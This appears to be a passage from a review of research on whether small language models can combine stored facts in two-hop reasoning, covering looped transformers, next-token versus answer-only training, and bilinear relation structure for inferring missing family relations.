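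Larger pretrained models showed signs of the same shortcut after fine-tuning on single facts. Following a novel's title with "was born in the city of" often raised the probability of the author's birthplace, even though the phrase makes no sense without the word "author". In the small models, stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights improved accuracy on the harder questions. These changes also moved the internal state for "Dana's parent" closer to the state for "Ines", which looks more like real two-step reasoning.

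Zhang and colleagues took a different approach in August 2026, changing the model instead of the data. They built their facts in the same way as Wang and colleagues, but separated the questions by which hop used a set-aside fact. They trained an ordinary transformer for 3.5 million steps and compared it with a looped one that ran the same layers twice:

| Facts that training never combined | Ordinary model | Looped model |
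|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 100% |
| First only | over 80% | 97% |
| Second only | near 0% | 97% |
| Both | near 0% | 84% |

One-hop questions had not trained the ordinary model's upper layers to retrieve the set-aside facts, because the lower layers had already retrieved the answer and the upper layers only had to pass it on.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained the upper layers further on the set-aside facts, with internal states instead of words as input. This substantially improved the answers that had been failing, even though the training included no new two-hop examples. The looped model doesn't need this training because it reuses its lower layers.

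In an appendix, the looped model's accuracy is about 60% when neither fact had appeared in a combination before. Deeper looped models did better, which may explain the difference from 84%. On sentences based on Wikidata, looped models scored 74% to 79% when only the second fact had not appeared in a combination, and 62% to 66% when neither had. The looped design therefore helps with more natural text, but less than with artificial symbols.

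### When the model has to predict every word

These results depend partly on how the researchers trained the models. In many controlled studies, a model learns to predict only the answer, whereas ordinary language models learn to predict every token, including those the preceding text leaves uncertain. After "Dana's parent's", for instance, the next word could be "parent", "employer" or "birthplace".

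In November 2026, Zhang and Chen compared the two methods in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. They used two separate networks, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts. The training data included all the single facts from both networks, but two-hop facts only from the first. The main test used two-hop questions about the second.

An ordinary eight-layer transformer and two looped models answered at most 1.2% of these questions correctly with either method. The looped model that succeeded in August was trained on 7.2 two-hop facts for each single fact it could combine, compared with two here. Zhang and Chen think this explains why the results differ, although doubling their ratio to four didn't help. Their three models also got less than a third of the new combinations from the first network right, so they had barely learned to combine familiar facts.

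The researchers then built a looped design called Baton. After the first pass, it gives the second pass the bridge entity in the same form the model uses when it reads the entity's name. On the second network, the most reliable version finished with an average score of 99% when training covered only the answer. When training covered every token, the same version peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49%, with final scores ranging from 14% to 86% across six runs.

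The models still answered every one-hop question about the second network correctly, so they hadn't forgotten the facts. They usually identified the bridge entity too, but failed on the second hop. Training towards average word frequencies instead of individual next words raised peak accuracy to 93%, but accuracy still fell afterwards. In one version of the experiment, the decline disappeared when the model was no longer trained to predict the words before the answer in two-hop sentences. The researchers don't know why predicting those words damages the second hop.

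In another test, they passed the bridge entity to the second loop as an internal state instead of a name. The model identified the right entity for at least 99.9% of the questions but answered no more than 3% correctly. This supports Balesni and colleagues' suggestion that a model may find the bridge entity in a form it can't use for another lookup.

The timing of a test can also make its result misleading. Wang and colleagues would have missed the success with familiar facts if they had stopped when the model fitted its training data. Zhang and Chen would have missed much of Baton's success if they had tested only the final models. These results come from very small models and one sentence pattern, but they are a good reason to test a model at several points in training.

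### Inferring missing parents

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, used invented families to test whether a model could work out facts missing from its training text. They created 1,000 families of ten people, with relations such as husband, son and sister. The training text included all 36 facts about each of 500 families, but left out the 12 facts about fathers and mothers for each of the other 500.

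The missing facts followed from the others. For example, if Karl's son is Milo and Ines's husband is Karl, then Milo's father is Karl. The model had to reverse "son" and use the marriage to tell that Karl was a father, not a mother. The task therefore tests the reversal curse as well as the ability to combine facts. Each child has only one father, so the task is easier than naming a parent's children, which Detkov and Thomson's models failed to do.

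The researchers trained 27 models, using nine levels of weight decay and three random starting points for each. All of them learned the training facts perfectly. On the missing parents, models with little weight decay did poorly. With more weight decay, some scored over 98% while others stayed below 40%. The low scores were barely better than guessing. Relatives shared a surname and each family had three fathers and three mothers, so a model that recognised only the family and the right type of parent would be correct a third of the time.

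Kim and colleagues then compared a successful model with an unsuccessful one. In the successful model, they could represent each relation as a matrix, a grid of numbers that scores how well two people fit the relation:

```
score = sᵀ M o
```

Here, s and o are the model's internal states for the two people, and M is the matrix for a relation such as "husband". In the middle layers, these scores identified the right person more than 95% of the time. Multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave one that worked for "father", and flipping the "husband" matrix gave one for "wife". The unsuccessful model had no such consistent structure. In models with this structure, changing one fact also changed related facts to match.

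The exposure study ran each mixture only once, so the differences between runs also affect how much weight to give its results. The unexposed group scored 1% or 2% in all nine runs, so that failure is unlikely to be bad luck. But the gap between 79% and 83% for the exposed group could easily come from the random starting point.
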